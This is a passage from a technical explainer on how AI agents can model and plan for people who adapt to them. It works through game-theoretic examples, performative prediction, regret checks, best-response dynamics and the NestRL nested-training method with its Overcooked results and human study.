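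- **The lender leads:** applicants inflate by 2 whenever θ is positive, so the lender's best choice is θ = 0.2. Predictions rise by 0.4, and the lender's loss, half the average squared error, is 0.4.
- **The applicants lead:** they maximise μ/(1 + μ²), which gives μ = 1. The lender responds with θ = 0.5. Predictions rise by 0.5, and the lender's loss is only 0.25.

Applicants restrain themselves in the second case because too much inflation would make the lender ignore the score. But the model treats them as a single player. One applicant among thousands can't noticeably change the formula and would gain by inflating by the full 2 points. People may therefore need to coordinate to lead a fast algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage and returned once prices had risen.

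Their proofs assume that one player updates much faster than the other, and that the applicants' average results approach the best available given how the lender behaves. Their experiments are simulations of 50,000 rounds, with the faster player updating 100 or 200 times in each round. When the speeds are similar, neither player sees a settled response from the other. *Deep mechanism design* describes how, as a result, the rules a planner designs while the players are learning suit the players' past behaviour, not their present one.

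This creates a problem for the two-stage procedure, which computes the AI agent's policy as if the agent were a follower. If developers deploy that policy unchanged for a year, people have time to adapt to it, and the agent becomes a leader. In the delegation game, such adaptation cut the agent's payoff from 4 to 0.

A player that never adapts is the extreme case. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* includes one called the "aware human", although all its players are simulated. Like a leader, this player works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that gives it the best result. In one game, which resembles a choice between two restaurants, each player gets 3 if both go to its favourite, 2 if both go to the other's favourite, and 0 if they go to different places. The aware human got its favourite against every learning opponent.

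Refusing to adapt helps a player only if the other player gives way, so two such players did badly together. Each insisted on its own favourite, and both got 0. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, neither swerved and both got −10.

### Adapting over repeated encounters

An AI agent can plan for people who adapt if its human model describes how they do so. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot can face the door or away from it. Facing the door gives its sensors a better view, but the person may prefer that it face away. If they disagree, the table doesn't move.

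In the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, a person remembers only the last few steps and switches to the robot's way of doing the task with probability α. This α, which is unrelated to the learning rates above, measures the person's adaptability. At 0 the person never switches, and at 1 they switch after a single disagreement. The robot doesn't know α at first and estimates it from how the person responds.

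Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to α = 0 and α = 0.75. Facing the door is worth 5 more than facing away, and each disagreement subtracts 1.

1. The chance that the person switches after one disagreement is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Insisting once has an expected gain of 0.375 × 5 = 1.875, more than its cost, so the robot insists.
2. If the person doesn't switch, the probability that α = 0.75 falls to 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. Insisting again has an expected gain of only 0.2 × 0.75 × 5 = 0.75, so the robot gives way.

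The rule for switching, including α, doesn't depend on the policy the robot eventually adopts. The two-stage procedure therefore applies to this person, as it does to the human who counted the agent's past choices in the repeated lifting game.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the approach online with 69 people, using videos of a simulated version of the task. Participants were significantly more likely to adopt the better way of carrying the table with this robot than with one that had learned to follow their preference. They also trusted it more than a robot that always insisted on the better way. A policy that ignores people's preferences may lower their trust, and perhaps their willingness to adapt in future. If so, α depends on the robot's policy, and the model would have to include this.

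In a second study, 43 people repeated the task. The researchers expected people who didn't adapt at first to come to trust the robot and then adapt more, but the results didn't support this. A third study, with 58 people, found that those who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a hallway. This suggests that adaptability is partly a stable trait, which makes it useful to include in a human model.

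People may also start with the wrong idea of what a robot can do and revise it as they watch. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models this with a reward function that changes as the person's expectations change, and the person responds to the robot's actions by maximising it. The robot can then decide when it is worth taking an action just to show what it can do.

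A robot's influence on people can fade if its model of them leaves out how they learn from its behaviour. A driver may brake the first time an autonomous car edges into their lane. But if the driver once fails to brake and sees the car back off, they have less reason to brake next time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that many methods for influencing people work at first but lose their effect as people adapt. They propose that the robot plan with a human model that changes in response to its actions, so that the robot accounts for how its current behaviour will affect people's later responses.

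### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem when they used statistical models to choose government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the relationships in such models partly reflect how people respond to the policy in force. If the policy changes, people's decision rules change too, so the old relationships may not predict what will happen. For example, records may show that households spend most of any lasting increase in income. A government that used this relationship to predict the effect of a one-year tax cut would overestimate spending, because people save more of an increase they know is temporary.

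Chasnov and colleagues' game shows how misleading a well-fitted model can be. Suppose researchers hold the AI agent's action at many different values and record the human's best choice for each. They will find

h = m/3 − 2/15,

which is correct for every constant m. They then deploy an agent that copies the human, so m = h. Putting this into the fitted formula gives a predicted human action of −0.2, but a human who minimises the bar chooses +0.2, and people in the first experiment ended up near there. More data with constant values of m wouldn't help, because the agent's policy has changed from a constant to a reaction.

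The human's cost function, by contrast, stayed the same throughout. Computing behaviour from people's goals, as Heitzig and Potham do in stage one, is therefore more robust than copying past actions, provided that the goals are right. But even the right goals don't predict behaviour if the assumption about what people expect from the agent is wrong. In this game, the same cost function leads to −0.2 if the human treats the agent as fixed and to +0.2 if the human takes its reaction into account.

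### Retraining until the policy stops changing

Developers might respond by deploying an agent, collecting new data and retraining it until nothing changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this process in *Performative Prediction*, which studies predictions that influence what they predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

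θ* minimises E[ loss(z; θ) ] over θ, where z is drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on its own data leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < c / b,

where ε limits how much the data shift when the model changes, c is the minimum curvature of the loss, and b limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. In short, people must not react too strongly to changes in the model.

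Suppose an AI agent in the storeroom waits at the crate for a share θ of each shift, and sets θ to its latest estimate of how often people come. For squared error, b and c are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If people come 0.2 + 0.6θ of the time, then ε = 0.6. If θ starts at 0, the next estimates are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and they approach 0.5. If people react more strongly and come 1.2θ − 0.1 of the time, kept between 0 and 1, then 0.5 is still stable, but retraining moves the estimates away from it. A first estimate of 0.4 eventually leads to 0, where the agent never waits at the crate, and a first estimate of 0.6 leads to 1, where it always does.

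The stable policies described earlier for the second stage are the same idea applied to an AI agent's policy instead of a prediction. There the human policies were fixed, so only the reward could change with the agent's policy. If people adapt to the agent, the transitions change too, and Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for retraining requires a penalty weight of

λ > 12 S^1.5 (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

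where S is again the number of states, and εₚ limits the response of the transitions as εᵣ limits that of the rewards. With 100 states, εₚ counts 250 times as much as εᵣ. A penalty that was already impractically large for fixed humans becomes much larger if they adapt.

If people best respond to whatever policy the developers deploy, a stable policy is the AI agent's part of a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds optimally to the other. The policy with the best results after people adapt is the one the agent would choose as leader. In the delegation game, the stable policy gives the agent 2.67 and the leader's policy gives it 3.33. In the lifting game, Joint and Solo are both stable, so rerunning the two-stage procedure with updated human models can bring back the problem of multiple equilibria that the procedure was designed to avoid.

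Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge that world models will "unavoidably sometimes have to make performative predictions". They suggest that counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under different conditions, might help. They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and so lead to wishful thinking.

The human model allows people to adapt to the agent's past behaviour, for example by learning from working with it. Someone who reads about an update may change their behaviour before the agent has done anything new, but the model would cover this only if the state also recorded what people have heard about the agent.

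## Testing a two-stage solution and repairing it

The two-stage procedure returns a policy for the AI agent, a policy for each human and a prediction of how well everyone will do. It doesn't show whether the humans would gain by acting differently or whether the group could do better. Three calculations and a short trial with people can help detect either problem before the AI agent goes into general use.

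### Human regret

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods that analyse games by simulation, define a player's regret as the most the player could gain by changing policy while everyone else's policy stays the same. For a human, this is

Regretₕ = max over πₕ′ of Uₕ(πₕ′, πᵣ) − Uₕ(πₕ, πᵣ),

where πₕ and πᵣ are the policies that the procedure has computed. If nobody's regret is above ε, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, and at ε = 0 an exact one. When stage two solves an ordinary Markov decision process exactly, the AI agent's regret is already zero, so only the humans' regret needs checking.

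With πᵣ and the other humans' computed policies fixed, each human also faces a Markov decision process, so the test takes one more run of dynamic programming for each human and goal. The average regret over goals can be small even when the regret for one goal is large, so the largest value is worth recording too.

In the lifting game with a cautious, rational human, both players choose Solo. The human gets 3 and would get 0 by going to the crate, so their regret is 0. In the delegation game, the agent works quickly and the human trusts it. The human gets 0 but could get 2 by checking, so their regret is 2.

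The regret doesn't measure how much the AI agent would lose if the human changed policy, so that loss has to be calculated separately. If checking quick work were worth only 0.1 to the human, the regret would be 0.1, but the human's switch would still cut the agent's payoff from 4 to 0. When the two share a payoff, the switch helps both equally. In the paperclip game at θ = 0.49, a human who makes two staples has a regret of 51 − 46.92 = 4.08, and both players gain that amount if the human teaches by making one of each product instead.

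Part of a Boltzmann human's regret comes from imperfect choice and will remain even when the human knows the AI agent well. Suppose a human with β = 1 expects the AI agent to act randomly in the lifting game, so the agent goes to the crate. The human averages 2.76 but could get 4. If the human knew the agent's policy, they would average 3.76 with the same β. Of the 1.24 regret, about 1 therefore comes from the mistaken expectation, which experience may correct, and about 0.24 from imperfect choice.

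Finding an exact best response is impractical in large games, as the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) notes. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses search and reinforcement learning to find an approximate one, and its method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent. The gain from a learned response is a lower limit on regret. If the response gains 2, the true regret is at least 2, but if it gains nothing, a better response may still exist. Trying only a short list of alternative human policies has the same weakness.

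### Varying the human model

The next check is to run both stages again with other assumptions about what the human expects, and with other values of β. The human policies will nearly always change, but this matters only if the AI agent's policy changes too.

In the lifting game, the agent should go to the crate if the human comes more than 20% of the time. A cautious human comes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2β)), which is 20% at β = ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. In the delegation game, the agent works carefully as long as the human trusts it at most two thirds of the time. The same calculation for other assumptions gives these ranges:

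| What the human expects | Lifting game: agent goes to the crate | Delegation game: agent works carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | β below 0.69 | for every β |
| Random behaviour | β below 2.77 | for every β |
| Joint, or careful work, 80% of the time | for every β | β below 1.73 |
| Always Joint, or always careful work | for every β | β below 0.69 |

Neither computed policy is robust. The agent carries boxes only if the human is fairly rational and expects little from it, and it works quickly only if the human is fairly rational and expects a lot.

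If developers can't tell from the evidence which human model is right, they can compare the largest possible loss from each policy. Compared with its best response, the agent loses at most 1 by going to the crate (when the human never comes) and up to 4 by carrying boxes (when the human always comes). In the delegation game, it loses at most 1 by working carefully and up to 2 by working quickly. In both games, the procedure chose the policy with the larger possible loss.

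People's habits and their beliefs about others are also worth varying, since Heitzig and Potham include both among the parts of the human model that wishful thinking could distort. One warning sign is a predicted payoff well above those from the other plausible models. In the delegation game, the procedure predicted a payoff of 4, the highest the agent can get.

### Looking for a better equilibrium

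If all the players share a payoff, a program can compute the best result for a single planner who controls them all. The planner's problem is also a Markov decision process, but with many more actions. If the players all have the same information as the planner, the planner's optimal policies form a Nash equilibrium, because no player can raise the shared payoff by changing only their own policy. In the lifting game the planner gets 4, so there is an equilibrium with a payoff 1 higher than the two-stage solution's. If only the human knows the goal, the players may be unable to match the planner's result.

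If payoffs differ, one has to solve the game jointly from several starting points. The delegation game has only one equilibrium, which gives each player 2.67.

| | Lifting game | Delegation game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoffs (human, AI agent) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Human regret | 0 | 2 |
| Payoffs after the human best responds | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Best equilibrium | 4, 4 | 2.67, 2.67 |

The lifting solution is consistent, because neither player would gain by changing policy alone, but it isn't good. The delegation solution isn't consistent, and once the human adapts, both players get worse payoffs than they would at the equilibrium.

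Finding a better equilibrium doesn't make the human switch to it. Suppose a rational human in the lifting game counts the AI agent's past choices, starting as if they had seen one Joint and one Solo, and comes to the crate once at least 60% of the count is Joint. At the first meeting, the agent has to wait at the crate for only one round. After 50 rounds of carrying boxes, it has to wait for 76 rounds, losing 1 unit of payoff in each, and it takes another 76 rounds of joint lifting to recover that loss. Running this check before deployment therefore avoids most of the waiting.

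In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) explain that an agent trained only with frozen partners follows its partner's convention, however poor, instead of trying to change it, because it has never met a partner who could switch. They add training partners who can each adapt to some conventions but not others. The agent then learns to find out which conventions its partner can follow and to steer the partner to the best of them. In their simulations, it outperformed earlier methods when its partners could follow more than one convention.

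### A limited trial with people

A trial should measure the human behaviour that the AI agent's choice depends on. Suppose the model for the lifting game predicts that 12% of people will come to the crate, but 9 of 30 do. If the model were right, a result that high would happen less than 1% of the time. The observed 30% is also above the 20% threshold so, going by the best estimate, the agent should now go to the crate. If only 5 of the 30 came, the result would fit the model, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 34%. That range includes the threshold, so the trial would be too small to settle what the agent should do.

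The trial also has to use the new policy and last long enough for people to react to it. Suppose the human in the delegation game has seen 20 careful jobs, finds out after each new job how the agent worked, and trusts it while more than two thirds of all jobs have been careful. If the new agent always works quickly, the human still trusts it for ten jobs, as predicted, but checks every job from the eleventh on. A ten-job trial would therefore confirm a human model that stops being accurate at the next job. The regret test has already identified checking as the human's better response, so that is the change to watch for.

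### Three repairs

One possible repair is to alternate the stages. Stage one runs again with the computed AI policy in place of the one originally assumed, then stage two runs again, and so on. In the lifting game, this stops immediately at Solo, so it doesn't find the better equilibrium. In the delegation game, it cycles through all four cells forever.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study alternating best responses in two-player games with random payoffs. If every best response is unique, alternation always ends in a pure equilibrium or a repeating cycle. When the players share a payoff, it always ends in an equilibrium, but a random game with 100 actions per player has about 50 pure equilibria on average, and the starting point determines which one the players reach. When their payoffs are unrelated, a large game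 has about one pure equilibrium on average and a 37% chance of having none, in which case alternation must cycle. When their interests are directly opposed, a large game almost never has a pure equilibrium.

The order of updates can matter when there are several humans. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found that in large games, players who update in a fixed order rarely reach a pure equilibrium, while players who update in a random order almost always do if one exists. With two players, a random order doesn't help, since nothing changes when the same player updates twice in a row.

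One repair is to add a level of human response by running stage one again, this time against the computed AI policy, and then running stage two again to produce the final AI policy. In the delegation game, the human now checks and the agent works carefully, for payoffs of 3 and 2. The human's regret falls from 2 to 1, and the remaining error doesn't harm the agent. If the human discovers that the agent works carefully and starts trusting it, the payoffs rise to 4 and 3. But if developers then recompute the agent's policy, the agent will go back to quick work. In the lifting game with a cautious human, the extra level changes nothing.

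Solving the game jointly gives 2.67 each in the delegation game and can give 4 in the lifting game. But it requires doing a large calculation, knowing the human's payoffs and choosing among equilibria, all of which the two-stage procedure was meant to avoid.

### Why the human model must limit how people adapt

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no algorithm can, in general, learn to cooperate with every partner, so building an AI agent that does this is not a general way to avoid modelling how people adapt. In the paper's setting, Alice and Bob play the same matrix game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had played the best fixed action from the beginning.

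Some partners make the problem trivially impossible by never forgiving a mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require Bob to be "open-ended", meaning that if Alice sticks to an action, its long-run average payoff is the same whatever happened before. Even so, for any N of at least 3 there is a game with N actions per player in which, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended Bob causes Alice a regret of at least

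½ · [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With 10 actions the limit is about 0.32, and it approaches ½ as N grows.

The proof uses a game that pays 1 if the two choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose Alice eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he matches only the action she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice usually gets 1/N when another action would have given her 1.
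2. Suppose she never stops exploring. Bob predicts how long she will try each action and starts matching it only after that. Any action would pay 1 if she kept to it, but she almost always gives up too soon.
3. An algorithm may do either, depending on chance. Bob then uses whichever strategy hurts Alice more, which gives the formula.

Bob needs to know Alice's algorithm, and in the third case there may be no computer program that can carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learning program could succeed with every open-ended partner that a program can simulate, so the result doesn't imply that people will be impossible to work with.

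A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary learners. Earlier guarantees for Alice assumed that she could judge an action within a fixed or slowly growing time, but a partner who counts all past actions takes longer to respond as the record grows. In the lifting game, for example, the human needed 76 rounds to change their mind. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt sensibly, for instance that each person responds to partners at lower levels of reasoning.

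### NestRL

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, turn this suggestion into a training method with three levels:

1. Level-0 agents follow hand-written rules and never adapt.
2. Level-1 agents train with several frozen level-0 agents and learn to adapt to each. They stand in for people.
3. The AI agent, at level 2, trains with a group of frozen level-1 agents. It doesn't know which one it has met and has to work this out from their shared history.

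This procedure still has two stages, since the human policies are fixed before the AI agent's training starts. But these policies respond to what the agent does, so the agent can learn to influence its partner.

#### The theorem on private codes

Biswas and colleagues want to rule out what they call signalling conventions. They define one as a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, rely on an arbitrary code unrelated to the task, and are incompatible with every other such pair. Their theorem states that nested training never produces a policy belonging to one, under three assumptions:

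- The level-0 policies contain no such codes.
- Each learner maximises its average reward with at least two lower-level partners. In addition, some single policy must form a pair of mutual best responses with every one of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen.

The proof works up one level at a time. Since some policy is best with every partner, any policy with the highest average must also be best with every partner. The conclusion is that the learner and each partner play best responses to each other. The learner's policy can't belong to a signalling convention, because its partners would then have to belong to one too, and they don't.

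The step to *mutual* best responses doesn't follow. The learner's policy is a best response to each partner, but the partner's policy may not be a best response to the learner's. Here is a counterexample, with a shared payoff:

| | Partner: plain 1 | Partner: plain 2 | Partner: coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner: a** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner: b** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the learner trains with the two plain partners. Action a forms a mutual best response with each, so the assumptions hold. Action b earns just as much in training, so the learner may choose b instead. But a partner facing b would prefer the coded reply, and (b, coded) is incompatible with every other equilibrium. If the coded reply is an arbitrary code, the learner has adopted half of a signalling convention, which contradicts the theorem. The proof would hold if we also assumed that every policy with the highest average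 reward forms a mutual best response with each partner.

The theorem also relies most on the second assumption, because it requires a policy that suits every partner perfectly, which often isn't possible. If one frozen human always goes to the crate and another always carries boxes, the AI agent can't match both in the first round. Sriraman and colleagues note that an agent that must adapt to its partner during play may earn less than one trained for that partner alone.

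The informal argument still holds despite these objections. A frozen partner can't invent a code together with the learner, although the learner can still pick up habits its partners happen to have.

#### Results in the kitchen

Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL in a version of *Overcooked* with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and the cooks can't cross to the other side or talk. They play five episodes in a row, with 40 time steps in each to deliver one dish. Each level-0 agent makes only one recipe.

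The test partners were ten new level-1 agents, trained with different random seeds. The table compares six network designs, five of them existing designs or variants, each trained with fixed level-0 partners and, separately, with adaptive level-1 partners.

| Network design | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
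| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |

Every network design improved, and three did at least as well as NestRL's own, so the choice of training partners mattered more than the network. But the test favours nested training because the test partners came from the same process as its training partners. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), an earlier version with eight test partners, reports a success rate of 90%, which rose to 93.5% when each pair played 25 episodes in a row.

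The agents' behaviour helps explain the improvement. Level-1 agents learned to wait to see which recipe their partner had chosen, and committed second in 85.5% of episodes. When two such agents play together, both may wait too long. The level-2 agent learned to commit first and did so in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23–46% for existing designs trained with fixed partners.

Joint training again produced agents that worked well only with their own partners, succeeding every time with them but only 18.75% of the time with new ones. NestRL's success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points with new partners. Even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together, so they must have differed in more than their recipe.

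In a harder kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time and the five other designs 28–41%. Here only NestRL had trained with adaptive partners, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its training from that of its network. The NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch its partner. Partners who could use the ingredient responded after a median of 12 steps, and the others after 29.

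OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 had no training in the game and received a written description of the kitchen. It succeeded more often than NestRL in the first kitchen (89% against 82%) but much less often in the second (33% against 77%). It could lead a partner who was able to follow, but it was slow to discover what a partner couldn't do. Its success rate in the second kitchen rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

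#### The study with people

In the final study, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, in the kitchen with three recipes.

| | NestRL | PACE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes delivered in time | 79.6% | 52.0% | 0.024 |
| "Adapted its behavior to coordinate with me" (out of 7) | 4.42 | 2.56 | 0.018 |
| Proactive (out of 7) | 4.24 | 2.92 | 0.071 |
| Felt rushed (out of 7) | 4.92 | 6.64 | 0.001 |

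NestRL's delivery rate also rose over the five episodes while PACE's stayed flat, and this difference was significant.

The study supports NestRL as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptive training partners. The existing designs kept their original training with fixed partners, and in simulation PACE did as well as NestRL once it trained with adaptive partners. A version of PACE with nested training would have been a better comparison. The participants had also practised for 11 episodes, mostly or entirely with rule-based partners. Since level-1 agents learn from rule-based partners too, the practice may have taught people the same habit of waiting, which is the behaviour NestRL is trained for.

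Another risk is that an agent trained only with partners who follow will keep trying to lead for too long when a person won't change recipe. ConventionPlay's final agent trains with a mixture of fixed and adaptive partners, which should make it more likely to give way.

### Conditions and what they imply

Heitzig and Potham assume that people can't see the AI agent's policy but adapt to its past behaviour. Other settings require changes to the procedure.

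| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the human see the AI agent's policy before acting? | Treat the agent as the leader: compute how the human would respond to each policy it might commit to, then choose the best. | Keep a fixed assumption about what the human expects, and check whether the agent's policy changes under other plausible assumptions. |
| Does the human adapt to the agent within the period? | Include the agent's past behaviour in the state, or train with adaptive partners. Require low human regret, and make the trial long enough for people to adapt. | One pass is enough if the human model is accurate. Regret then measures what the human loses, not what they will do next. |
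| Does the human have a dominant action, one that is best whatever the agent does? | For a rational human, stage one gives the right policy under any assumption about the agent. Check that the human really has this preference. | Run all four checks, and look especially for a better equilibrium that the assumption excluded. |
| Does the human need to teach the agent what they want? | Add a level of human response, or have the agent commit to how it will interpret demonstrations. If the payoff is shared, the one-pass policy is a safe starting point. | Compute the human policy without teaching. The agent can still learn from ordinary behaviour. |
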